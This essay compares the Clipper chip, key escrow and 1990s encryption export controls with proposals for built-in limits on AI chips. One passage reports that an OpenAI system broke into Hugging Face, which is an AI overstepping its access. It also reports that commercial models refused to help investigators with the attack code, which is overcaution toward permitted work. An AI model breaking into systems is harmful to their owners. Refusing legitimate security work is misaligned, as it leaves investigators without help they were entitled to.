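# The Clipper Chip and the 1990s Encryption Fight as a Precedent for Governing AI Chips

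## Two disputes: encryption in the 1990s and AI chips today

The crypto wars were a dispute in the United States, from about 1993 to 2000, over whether the government could limit the public's use of strong encryption. ("Crypto" here is short for cryptography, not cryptocurrency.) The government promoted a telephone chip called Clipper, which scrambled calls but left a spare key with federal agencies, and it required a licence to export strong encryption products. By January 2000 it had given up on the chip and most of the licensing. US policymakers are now debating whether to build limits into the chips that train and run AI systems. Opponents of such limits often cite Clipper in response, and the strength of that argument depends on what happened in the 1990s and why.

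### Encryption, keys and key length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right secret can read it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history of the dispute from a pro-encryption institute, uses the usual terms: the readable message is the plaintext, the secret is the key, and the scrambled result is the ciphertext. For a computer, the key is a string of bits, ones and zeros. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper without the key can do no better than try every possible string, and each added bit doubles the number of strings.

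In 1994 the government would normally refuse to license the export of software with keys longer than 40 bits. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. The longer key requires almost no extra computation from its user, but an eavesdropper trying every key has 65,536 times as much work to do. The key-length limit in a regulation could therefore determine whether an intelligence agency was able to read a message. In a 1997 bulletin that Kehl and colleagues quote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, complained that the government had set the exportable key size at whatever the National Security Agency could crack.

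For most of the twentieth century this hardly mattered to the public, because soldiers, diplomats and spies were almost the only people with good ciphers. Two people also had to share a key before they could exchange secret messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described public-key cryptography, which removed that requirement by giving each person a pair of linked keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the owner of the private key can unlock it, so strangers could now write to each other in secret. In 1991 Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that brought the method to ordinary email and files.

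Police and spies had different reasons to dislike this. The FBI relied on wiretaps, which are of little use if police can't decrypt the calls. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that warned unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary" for crime and argued for prohibiting any cryptography that the police could not decrypt in real time. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried more about mass-market products. Stewart Baker, its general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that the agency expected hobbyists and small companies to make mistakes it could exploit. It badly wanted to prevent large firms from selling competent encryption, which would reach everyone, including people who had never thought about encryption.

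### Escrow and export licences

Key escrow was the government's attempt to let people use strong encryption while keeping its own ability to read their communications. A third party keeps a copy of the user's key and gives it to the authorities when they show legal permission. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), officials presented Clipper as a "voluntary program" in which two separate bodies would each hold half of the secret for every device. They also raised the question of whether they would seek legal restrictions if the voluntary program failed, but did not answer it directly. The administration said neither that it would prohibit encryption nor that Americans had a right to an unbreakable product.

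Export control was the older policy. The government classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. The policy also affected the home market, because many firms could not afford to make two versions and sold the weaker export one everywhere. The two policies later merged when officials offered looser export rules to companies that agreed to build in a way of recovering keys.

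The main dates are these:

- 16 April 1993: The White House announces Clipper and a review of encryption policy.
- February 1994: The review ends, and the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) sets out the steps to follow from it. The government adopts Clipper's design as a standard for federal purchases.
- Mid-1994: Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, shows that a user can keep Clipper's encryption and defeat the police access.
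- 1995 and 1996: Officials propose software versions of escrow, with private companies holding the keys.
- 15 November 1996: President Clinton moves commercial encryption off the munitions list and puts the Commerce Department in charge of it. Clinton (1996), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, cited the spread of encryption for legitimate privacy and the economic importance of the market.
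- 1997: The OECD, a body of mostly wealthy countries, declines to endorse escrow, and the European Commission rejects it outright.
- 16 September 1999: The White House announces that it will lift most of the export limits.
- 14 January 2000: The new export rules take effect.

That last step loosened the controls substantially but did not repeal them. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), companies could sell encryption of any key length to foreign individuals and businesses, though most products still needed a technical review first. Sales to foreign governments still required a licence unless the product was an ordinary retail one, and the ban on sales to seven states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism stayed in place. In *Clinton Administration Streamlines Encryption Rules* (2000), a release from USIS, the government's overseas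 information service, Commerce Secretary William Daley described the change as adjusting to "marketplace realities". Saying that the controls "failed" is accurate if it means that the government gave up most of them.

### The sides

Within the government, the White House sponsored escrow, the NSA chose the cipher inside Clipper, and the FBI wanted its wiretaps to keep working. Baker recalls Vice-President Gore praising escrow for avoiding the unsatisfying compromises that every other option required. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was the best-known defender of escrow outside government.

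Clipper's opponents were an odd mixture of companies, civil liberties groups and programmers. Software and computer firms, led by Microsoft and the cryptography company RSA Data Security, feared losing foreign sales. AT&T agreed to put Clipper in its new secure telephone, but it also belonged to a coalition that wrote to the president with concerns about the chip, and it employed the man who found the flaw. Civil liberties groups such as the EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center objected to the government holding keys at all. On the day of the announcement, EFF (1993) protested that the administration had settled a central question before taking any public comment. The cypherpunks, a loose network of programmers organised over mailing lists, thought people should protect their privacy with software and not wait for the law to do it. They called for a boycott of AT&T. Much of today's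 cryptocurrency movement descends from them.

These groups needed each other. Looking back, Baker thinks privacy campaigners and academics would probably have lost on their own, but that Silicon Valley and the privacy community usually win together. He was on the losing side, and Jarvis and Martin collected his account in 2021, more than two decades after the events. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to talk. But the alliance is well documented, and something like it has formed again.

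### AI chips as a point of control

An AI accelerator is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time, which is most of the work of training or running a neural network. Many accelerators descend from graphics processors, so people also call them GPUs. Nvidia, an American company, is the dominant seller. Developers of the largest models link many thousands of these chips in data centres and run them for weeks or months.

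Governments take an interest in chips because they are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy code or a finished model at almost no cost, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can design or make the best ones. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the rules many times.

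The chip restrictions can be evaded, and they are blunt. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Once a chip had left the country, neither its maker nor the Commerce Department could reliably tell who had it, so the rules fell on whole classes of buyers, most of them harmless. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a given dangerous capability takes less hardware each year, and a control aimed at that capability has to keep widening.

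A limit built into the chip, known as a hardware-enabled mechanism, is meant to make the rules narrower and harder to evade. The chip might answer a signal from a server quickly enough to show that it cannot be in China. It might cap how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so that a buyer could not join many of them into one training cluster. Or it might need an operating licence, and slow down or stop when the licence expires. The working paper suggests that exporters should be able to update some of these settings after the sale, to keep up with AI progress. That helps with the widening problem, but it also lets someone other than the owner change what the chip will do, which is what opponents object to.

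### The argument from precedent

People with quite different interests argue that the encryption controls of the 1990s failed, that limits built into AI chips resemble them, and that these limits will therefore also fail or do harm.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, because officials suspected that someone could track it and switch it off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Within a week Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, written by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Reber uses Clipper as the classic example of how a backdoor gives enemies a central weakness to exploit and damages users' trust. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors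 and kill switches in GPUs* notes that the essay came out in both English and Chinese, while members of Congress were backing a Chip Security Act. Nvidia was addressing both foreign customers who feared that a kill switch existed and American lawmakers who might require one, and it stood to lose sales over both. Its financial interest is a reason to check Reber's premises, but it does not make them false, and the summons is some evidence that foreign buyers care about backdoors.

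Others are decentralists, who hold that no government or company should be able to control a powerful technology. *America Should Out-Open China*, by the cryptocurrency lobbying group Coin Center, is about open-weight models (AI models that anyone can download and run) rather than chips, but it uses the precedent in its most general form. It responds to a July 2026 break-in by an OpenAI system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators found that the commercial models they tried first refused to handle the attack code, so they finished the investigation with a Chinese open-weight model. Coin Center draws a parallel with Clipper, arguing that criminals would never have volunteered to use the chip, so a built-in restraint binds only the people who were no threat. It also defends technology "without a government-accessible chokepoint" as a matter of principle.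 A secure enough mechanism would answer much of Nvidia's case but not Coin Center's, because Coin Center objects to anyone having that power.

The White House proposed Clipper as a voluntary backdoor, although National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026), a commentary on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, describes it as mandatory for all telecommunications equipment. Critics had reason to doubt that it was truly voluntary, because the FBI had earlier wanted a ban and the government planned to sway the market with its own purchases. Still, nobody had to buy Clipper, so it could fail for lack of customers. If the law allowed exports only of AI chips with a built-in limit, a buyer who disliked the limit would have to find another supplier or go without.

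An argument from the 1990s against controls on AI chips has to specify which failure it expects to recur. The Clipper chip never caught on, so the damage it might have done to everyone's security remained mostly a prediction. Export licensing of encryption lasted for years and put weakened products into the hands of real users, and by the late 1990s researchers had publicly shown how easily they could break them. Since the evidence of harm comes mainly from export licensing and the evidence of rejection mainly from Clipper, a critic who predicts both for AI chips has to argue for each separately.

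Clipper is also a useful precedent only if whatever defeated it is present in the case of AI chips, and accounts of the cause differ. Kehl and colleagues credit a broad public campaign and call Blaze's discovery the final blow. If a design flaw was decisive, the lesson may only be to design chips better, and CNAS uses Clipper this way, as a bad example in contrast to the security module in Apple's phones. If free software such as PGP made control pointless, the precedent applies poorly, because nobody can download an accelerator. Several people Jarvis and Martin interviewed also say PGP was too hard to use to have worried policymakers much. Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. That cause would carry over well, and the Chinese summons looks a lot like it. But the fear rested on a forecast that foreigners would refuse products with escrowed keys,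 and Baker recalls that "nobody looked too closely" at that forecast. He thinks a version that kept Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, under Turkish courts, might have sold.

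## The Clipper chip: how key escrow worked and why it failed

Clipper began as a change to a product AT&T had already built. In 1992 the company announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted the call. It used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's published cipher, with a 56-bit key. AT&T first offered it to business executives at $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023).

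The FBI had no practical way to listen to calls encrypted with DES. In February 1993 its director, William Sessions, told the White House that AT&T would have 10,000 DES units ready by 1 April (Sessions, 1993). He proposed that the government buy 9,000 units with a different chip inside, at about $1,000 each, or $9 million in all. The money would most likely come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes the purchase as AT&T's incentive to cooperate. The NSA hurriedly drew up an escrow scheme for the replacement chip, and AT&T recalled the DES version after the White House announced Clipper. The cipher itself was older. The federal standard cites a classified specification for it dated May 1991.

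### One call

Both callers needed a box. When they switched to secure mode, the boxes exchanged public values that let each one calculate the same secret number. An eavesdropper could not calculate it, even after hearing the whole exchange. This number was the 80-bit session key, which was used for one call. Each box also displayed a four-character code derived from the key. If the callers read their codes aloud and the codes matched, nobody was intercepting the call by using a separate key with each of them.

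The fullest public account of the next steps is by Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, an article from September 1994. Neither was a neutral observer: Dorothy Denning had reviewed the cipher for the government, and Miles Smid ran the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes federal technical standards. The box passed the session key to the Clipper chip, which would encrypt the digitised voice with Skipjack, an NSA cipher that scrambles 64 bits at a time. But the chip also had to produce a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a block of data from which an authorised listener could recover the session key. It did so in three steps:

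1. It encrypted the session key under its unit key, a permanent secret number that belonged to that one chip.
2. It attached its serial number and a checksum, a short number calculated from the session key and other data so that the receiver could detect tampering.
3. It encrypted the whole package under the family key, a secret number that all the compatible chips held.

| Part of the LEAF | Size | Purpose |
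|---|---|---|
| Encrypted session key | 80 bits | Unlocks this one call for anyone with the unit key |
| Serial number | 32 bits | Shows the police which unit key to ask for |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test the LEAF |
| Total | 128 bits | |

These sizes do not appear in NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), federal standard FIPS 185. It sets the session key at 80 bits but omits the layout of the LEAF, which the government had classified.

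The box sent the LEAF along with the call. The receiving chip removed the family-key layer, checked the checksum, and decrypted the call only if the checksum was right. It already had the session key, so it had no other use for the LEAF, and it couldn't have opened the inner layer because it did not hold the sender's unit key. The other box sent its own LEAF in the opposite direction, and both directions used the same session key.

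The government kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a phone that used the cipher without the LEAF. Secrecy ruled out software, because a programmer can take a program apart and copy the cipher. Skipjack could therefore exist only inside a chip that resisted attempts to open and read it. In its notice adopting the standard, *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994), NIST estimated that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat the chip's protections.

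The cipher was secret, so buyers could not inspect it, and the government invited a few outside cryptographers to do it for them. They reported no significant risk that it had a hidden trapdoor or could be broken by any known method. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) later pointed out that the reviewers had limited time and resources.

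### One wiretap

The government split each unit key before the chip went into a phone. A computer in a secure room generated the key and its two halves while officers from both escrow agents, NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division, were present. The halves combine by a bit-by-bit operation called exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If one agent holds 1011 and the other holds 0110, the key is 1101. Someone with only 1011 learns nothing about the key, because every four-bit key is still equally possible. Each agent took its halves away on encrypted floppy disks and locked them in safes that needed two people to open.

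A wiretap then went like this in the system as it stood in 1994:

1. Investigators got a court order, and the phone company routed the line to a monitoring site.
2. If the call turned out to be encrypted, they passed it through a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board. It removed the family-key layer from the LEAF and displayed the chip's serial number.
3. They sent the serial number to both escrow agents and certified that they had legal authority. A government attorney had to confirm this.
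4. Officers from each agent took the right disks from the safe and carried them by hand to the monitoring site.
5. The processor joined the halves into the unit key, used it to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.
6. When the authorisation ran out, the investigators erased the unit key and notified both agents.

Police could decrypt both sides of a conversation with one person's unit key. After a commenter asked for access to both sides of a live conversation, NIST noted that police might be able to decrypt only one side if each direction used a different session key, and it changed the standard to require a single session key for both. Police could then decrypt later calls from the same phone without retrieving its unit key from escrow again.

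In September 1994, law enforcement had one prototype decrypt processor, and the escrow agents had not yet released any working keys. The government planned to automate the hand deliveries and cut the wait to two hours. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

The unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt any recorded transmission from that phone, whether sent before or after they got the key. When an industry group raised this, NIST replied that procedures would control the use of the key and that future chips might include technical limits. Protection against a dishonest official therefore depended on locked safes, audits and the rule that investigators erase the key afterwards. Sessions had acknowledged in his briefing that the list of chip keys gave access to every Clipper device.

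### The forged access field

Matt Blaze worked at Bell Labs, which a group from the NSA visited after the White House announced Clipper. The group answered questions, and Blaze and a colleague posted a neutral summary of the meeting online. A week later the agency invited him to its headquarters. He went home with samples of a prototype card that plugged into a computer and carried Capstone, an extended version of Clipper meant for email and files. The NSA asked only that he play with it, and agreed that he could publish. He ran his tests on the card because it took commands directly from a program. To test the AT&T phone, he would have had to pull out the chip and build his own connection to it.

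Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, asked what forced a user to send a genuine LEAF. The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not confirm the serial number or decrypt the session key. It could test only the checksum. The card rejected a LEAF if even one bit had been changed or if it came from an earlier session key. But the checksum was only 16 bits long. If someone presented 128 random bits as a LEAF, the chip would decrypt them with the family key, and the result would pass the checksum test about one time in 65,536.

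A forger can work alone, feeding random strings to his own card until it accepts one. He then sends that string to the other person in place of the real LEAF. Each try took Blaze about 38 milliseconds, so the average of 65,536 tries took about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. Blaze built a file-encryption program that used the trick, and apart from a delay of 30 to 50 minutes it worked exactly like one that sent a real LEAF. A police officer who decrypted the forged LEAF would find a meaningless serial number.

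The flaw let a forger defeat the wiretap, but it didn't help anyone read an encrypted message. The forger's message was still protected by the same 80-bit cipher, and he was safer than before because he had closed off one way of getting at it.

Blaze's attack also did little to phone calls. Nobody will wait 42 minutes for a call to connect, and Denning and Smid replied that the AT&T phone had no outside connection for testing LEAFs and would give up if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Even if a forger got through to an ordinary Clipper user, that user's phone would send a genuine LEAF, and the police could decrypt both sides of the call if they got that phone's unit key. Email has no return LEAF, so the attack worked there as Blaze described.

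Blaze credits the idea to Ken Shirriff. Before Blaze's experiment, on 27 January 1994, Shirriff suggested on an internet discussion group that the checksum might be vulnerable to guessing. The government announced the adoption of the standard eight days later.

The LEAF was weak partly because it had little room for a checksum. An earlier version had a 25-bit serial number, which the government decided was too short and lengthened to 32 bits. In a 128-bit LEAF with an 80-bit encrypted key, a 25-bit serial number would have left 23 bits for the checksum instead of 16. A forger's search would then have taken 128 times as long, or nearly four days on one card.

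Blaze considered several repairs, most of which had drawbacks. Slower checking would inconvenience honest users more than a forger, who could run the search overnight. A card that locked itself after too many bad LEAFs would let an attacker disable other people's cards by injecting noise into their messages, though Denning and Smid expected the production cards to have some safeguard of this kind. A longer LEAF would mean redesigning chips and the products around them. The least disruptive repair kept the LEAF at 128 bits. It would include only 64 bits of the encrypted session key, use the freed space for a 32-bit checksum, and leave the police to guess the missing 16 bits, which would take good hardware a few seconds. A forger with one card, testing LEAFs as fast as Blaze did, would then need about five years. This flaw was therefore probably fixable. Blaze was less sure that any version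 could stop two people who both wanted to cheat, since they could agree never to send a LEAF.

NIST (1994) responded to Blaze that June with a technical fact sheet, which repeated that the technology was available to private users "on a strictly voluntary basis". Because use was in fact voluntary, the flaw had little practical importance. A private customer who disliked the LEAF did not have to forge one, because he could buy a different product.

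### Why hardly anyone used it

The best-supported explanation for Clipper's failure is that nobody outside the government had to buy it and very few people wanted to. NIST called use of the standard "totally voluntary". Even federal agencies could choose another cipher, and the standard mainly let them use Clipper instead of DES without needing a waiver. The National Research Council's committee observed that executive action alone could not in general compel private buyers, and cited an October 1994 Congressional Research Service opinion that a wider mandate would need a new law. Private sales therefore depended on customers willing to buy a phone that the police could tap when phones without that feature were legal and on sale.

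AT&T also sold phones without key escrow. By early 1996 it had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 units of the 3600 series in four versions, according to a National Research Council committee that checked with the company. The version with only a Clipper chip went mainly to the government. Two versions had AT&T's own ciphers and no escrow, and the fourth had both Clipper and AT&T's ciphers and used whichever cipher the other phone supported. If the government did buy the 9,000 units the FBI had planned, everyone else bought between 1,000 and 6,000, some of them without Clipper. In a photo caption titled *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze writes that the government was the only major customer and that most of its units sat unopened in storage for over ten years. Blaze opposed the programme, but the sales figures also suggest that the government bought most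 of the phones. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, lists the AT&T phone as the only product that ever used the chip.

The escrow-free versions did not sell in large numbers either, which weakens the claim that the phone would have sold well without escrow. Few people were willing to pay for an encrypted phone, and each buyer needed someone at the other end who had also bought one. The price of the Clipper chip does not explain the poor sales. Crypto Museum gives $16 for a blank chip and $26 for a programmed one, and The Register's *Remember the Clipper chip?*, a report of a talk by Blaze, gives about $30. Even the highest of these prices is only about 3 per cent of the price of a $1,000 phone. AT&T had also told the FBI that the unit would cost the government about the same with either DES or Clipper.

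The cost of a chip mattered much more on computers. Blaze argues that companies were becoming able to add encryption in software at almost no cost per copy, and that Clipper made it expensive hardware again. A company writing an email program could include a published cipher for free, while hardware encryption meant asking every customer to buy a card. Four industry organisations and seven individuals told NIST that software would be more useful and cheaper. NIST answered that software is easy to change, so a secure software version of escrow had been hard to design.

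Distrust was widespread. NIST received public comments on the proposed standard from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and nearly all the industry and individual comments opposed adoption.

| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 19 | 213 |
| The algorithm was secret | 15 | 193 |
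| Escrow might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| Adoption was premature before policy was settled | 8 | 181 |
| US firms would become less competitive abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The public needed guarantees against a later ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

The column for individuals reflects organised campaigning more than public opinion. The EFF collected 225 of the 298 industry and individual comments by email and forwarded them, and most repeated its points. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility's petition against the chip drew more than 50,000 signatures, according to Discourse Magazine's *Sinking the Clipper Chip* (2025), but it has the same limit because it includes only people who objected strongly enough to sign.

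The industry column is better evidence, and it is somewhat at odds with Jarvis and Martin's conclusion that fear for foreign sales was decisive. Almost twice as many organisations complained about the secret algorithm as about competitiveness abroad. The two complaints overlap, since foreign customers have good reason to avoid a cipher that only the US government can inspect. Companies were also commenting on a standard for federal purchasing, so exporters had less reason to mention foreign sales. Still, the table suggests that the sales argument may not be the whole explanation.

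NIST changed some technical wording and adopted the standard. In response to fears of a ban, it said the administration had announced that it would not propose new laws to limit encryption. It kept the Skipjack algorithm secret because publishing it would have let anyone build it without escrow. The secrecy was probably not hiding a weakness, since the NSA itself published the cipher in 1998, after Clipper had failed. But customers in 1994 could not know this and had only the outside reviewers' word.

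The most basic complaint, though few commenters made it, was that criminals could get around Clipper. A criminal who owned a Clipper device could encrypt his message with another program before passing it to the chip, so investigators who opened the Clipper layer would find more ciphertext underneath. Blaze thought this barely counted as an attack, because anyone who trusted the other program had no need for Clipper. The administration replied that it wanted to make strong escrowed devices common and cheap, which it hoped would reduce demand for products without escrow. Many criminals would then have used Clipper out of convenience, as they used ordinary phones. The theory is reasonable, but it depended on millions of people using Clipper, and the phones sold only in the thousands.

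Blaze's discovery was the least important of these causes, though it is the best remembered. The New York Times put it at the top of its front page, and both The Register and Kehl and colleagues credit it with finishing Clipper off. Blaze himself thinks his paper may have hastened the end of a scheme that would have failed anyway. His view is more persuasive because the flaw could not be exploited on the only product for sale, it did not harm users, and the NSA was already planning countermeasures. No sales figures show that buyers left after the news. The discovery did embarrass the government, whose case for keeping the design secret rested on the claim that experts had checked it.

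### Escrow after Clipper

The government began looking for a way to do key escrow without the chip before it adopted the chip as a standard. In August 1993 NIST invited software companies to help devise escrow in software. Software plans followed in 1995 and 1996, and the name eventually changed from "key escrow" to "key recovery". By then "escrow" had also come to cover services a business might want for itself, such as a spare copy of a key an employee had lost. These schemes failed too, even with easier export licences as a reward, and Blaze says the government gave up at the end of the decade.

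The failure of the later escrow schemes is useful evidence about Clipper because they dropped much of what people had complained about. Customers no longer needed special hardware, and the government no longer had to hold the keys. If hardware costs or distrust of federal agencies had been the main obstacle, these schemes should have done noticeably better. But they still gave police access to live communications, the feature that offered buyers the least. A company can use a spare key to its stored files because losing the only key means losing the files, but it has no use for a spare key to a phone call because a caller can redial if a secure call fails.

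For years, encryption did not cause the loss of wiretaps that the FBI had feared. In 2011 Blaze examined the latest official wiretap report, which covered 3,194 cases from 2010. Investigators had encountered encryption in six of them, and it had not kept them from the evidence in any of the six. He argued that investigators had adapted by targeting the computers that held messages in readable form. The figures predate messaging apps that encrypt everything by default, and they may miss cases in which investigators expected encryption and so did not request a wiretap.

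## Export controls on encryption and why they were relaxed

Clipper was voluntary, but companies had to obey the export rules if they wanted to sell encryption abroad. These rules were older than the chip and affected far more people.

### How the licences worked

In the United States, the State Department controlled exports of munitions, and the Commerce Department controlled exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Until late 1996, the government treated almost all encryption as a munition, whatever its purpose. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes what this meant for companies. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, so they saw the dispute from industry's side.

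Munitions exporters needed an individual licence that named the product and the customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a buyer allowed for choosing a whole computer system. Many software makers sold through resellers and did not know who their final customers were. When Commerce officials considered a dual-use product, they weighed whether foreigners could buy something similar elsewhere, but the State Department did not have to. It could refuse a licence for a sale it thought militarily unwise, even if the buyer would go to another supplier.

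Officials tried to separate military from civilian encryption by its strength. This worked badly because a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security reached a compromise under which products using either of two RSA ciphers would get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

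According to Diffie and Landau, a personal computer in 1992 could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key by brute force in about a month. Such encryption was too weak to protect a company's product plans, but it was still inconvenient for the NSA, whose equipment has a fraction of a second to select which intercepted messages to record. If even a few per cent of the world's messages had used 40-bit encryption, the agency could not have sorted them quickly enough and would have had to store far more than it wanted.

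The export rules also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited it. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and few American buyers cared enough about security to make a separate, stronger version worthwhile. Selling a stronger version at home also let foreign customers know that theirs was worse. Diffie and Landau think that by the 1990s the government valued the controls at least as much for their effect at home as for their effect abroad.

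### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant

The table shows how long it would take to try every key at 88 billion keys a second, the speed of a machine the EFF built in 1998. That machine could attack only one cipher, so the other rows are for hypothetical machines that attack other ciphers at the same speed. On average, a search finds the key halfway through.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
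|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 120 billion billion years |

The first well-known public break of export-grade encryption was of a 40-bit key. In July 1995 Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP, posted a recording of an encrypted session from the export version of Netscape's web browser and challenged readers to decrypt it. The export version used a 128-bit key but sent 88 of those bits unencrypted, which left 40 secret. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, calculated that the machines he could borrow would take at most 15 days to try every key. He used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and found the key in eight days. Three programmers in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found it two hours earlier.

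*WhiSSLing in the Dark* (Newsbytes, 1995) reported that Netscape valued the computing time at about $10,000 and pointed out that breaking another message would take another eight days. A thief had cheaper ways to get a credit card number. Doligez agreed that he had proved nothing new, because he had used an obvious method on the weakest setting. But the price soon fell. *Netscape 40-bit cracking. The new computing benchmark?* (Weld Pond, 1995) relayed a magazine report that a Massachusetts company had done the same with a single $83,000 computer, at a cost the company put at $584 a session. By then Wells Fargo had begun letting customers manage their accounts through Netscape, and a bank password is worth more to a thief than one card number.

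Doligez's machines would have needed up to 2,700 years to search the 56-bit keys of DES. In early 1998, tens of thousands of computers cooperating over the internet took 39 days to find one. Officials used figures like these to argue that DES was safe enough, and the EFF set out to show they were wrong. In July 1998 its DES Cracker, an ordinary PC connected to a large array of custom chips, found a key in 56 hours. The EFF put the total cost at under $250,000. The machine's designers say, in an account on the website of the chip company Rambus, that most of this went to one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

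The EFF's machine found the DES key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys, which was somewhat lucky. In January 1999 a worldwide team working with the EFF reached 240 billion keys a second and found another DES key in just under 23 hours, according to EFF (1999). Cryptographers had known for years that such a machine was possible. The security expert Bruce Schneier said the news was how cheaply the EFF had built it, at a time when the Justice Department and the FBI were denying that anyone could.

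The EFF published the machine's full design only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

### Zimmermann and the printed book

The EFF was using a loophole that Philip Zimmermann, the author of PGP, had already tested. Zimmermann had rushed to release PGP in 1991 because a nonbinding resolution in a Senate crime bill called on makers of communications equipment to give the government a way to read their customers' messages. He wanted Americans to have strong encryption before Congress could ban it, and he gave the program away so it would spread widely. It soon spread abroad, and its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed.

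The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of exporting a munition without a licence. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he told a court that customs officers had held and questioned him at Dulles airport in November 1994 and refused his requests for a lawyer. He denied putting the program on the internet himself. His lawyer said he had given it to friends to promote his belief in privacy.

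While the investigation continued, Zimmermann and MIT Press prepared to publish PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. They printed it in a typeface that a scanner could read, so a buyer could convert the pages back into a working program. Zimmermann explained in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that the government would find it politically awkward to block the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. The State Department had already cleared another book that contained encryption code but had refused to clear a floppy disk of the same code, and the engineer Phil Karn had challenged that refusal in court.

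In January 1995 MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that the PGP book was free of the export rules. After getting no answer, it wrote again, saying it would publish unless it heard back within ten days, and in March it put the book on sale for $55. Zimmermann heard that the three agencies involved could not agree on what to do. By September the mathematician Hortmann (1995) had described in *new source of PGP sourcecode* how he rebuilt the program at the University of Bremen by scanning the book. The book's foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but international booksellers did not seem to notice the warning.

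Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that the book contributed to the decision, since the government would have had to explain why it was prosecuting a man for spreading a program that bookshops were selling. Another possibility is that prosecutors could not prove who had put PGP on the internet. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* reported that William Keane, the prosecutor in charge, stressed that the law had not changed.

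In 1997 activists repeated the exercise on a larger scale with a new version, PGP 5. They bought the source code in 12 volumes totaling 6,000 pages, took it to Norway and scanned it. *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (Antonomasia, 1997) reports that about 80 volunteers proofread the result before the program would compile. An unlicensed copy was already on a server in the Netherlands, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* noted at the time. The activists used the books because they wanted a copy that Europeans could use legally, which mattered most to businesses and other users who would not risk breaking the law.

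PGP's spread abroad did less damage to the export controls than it might seem, because the NSA worried mainly about mass-market products. The controls could not stop determined people from getting a free program, but for most of the 1990s they kept strong encryption out of ordinary software. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, call them "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption in the United States and abroad.

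### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study the policy, and in 1996 the council's committee opposed much of it. Critics had expected the committee to support the policy, because many of its sixteen members had worked for the government and thirteen had received security clearances. The committee concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the harms and that DES products should be easy to export. It wanted to relax the controls in stages rather than abolish them.

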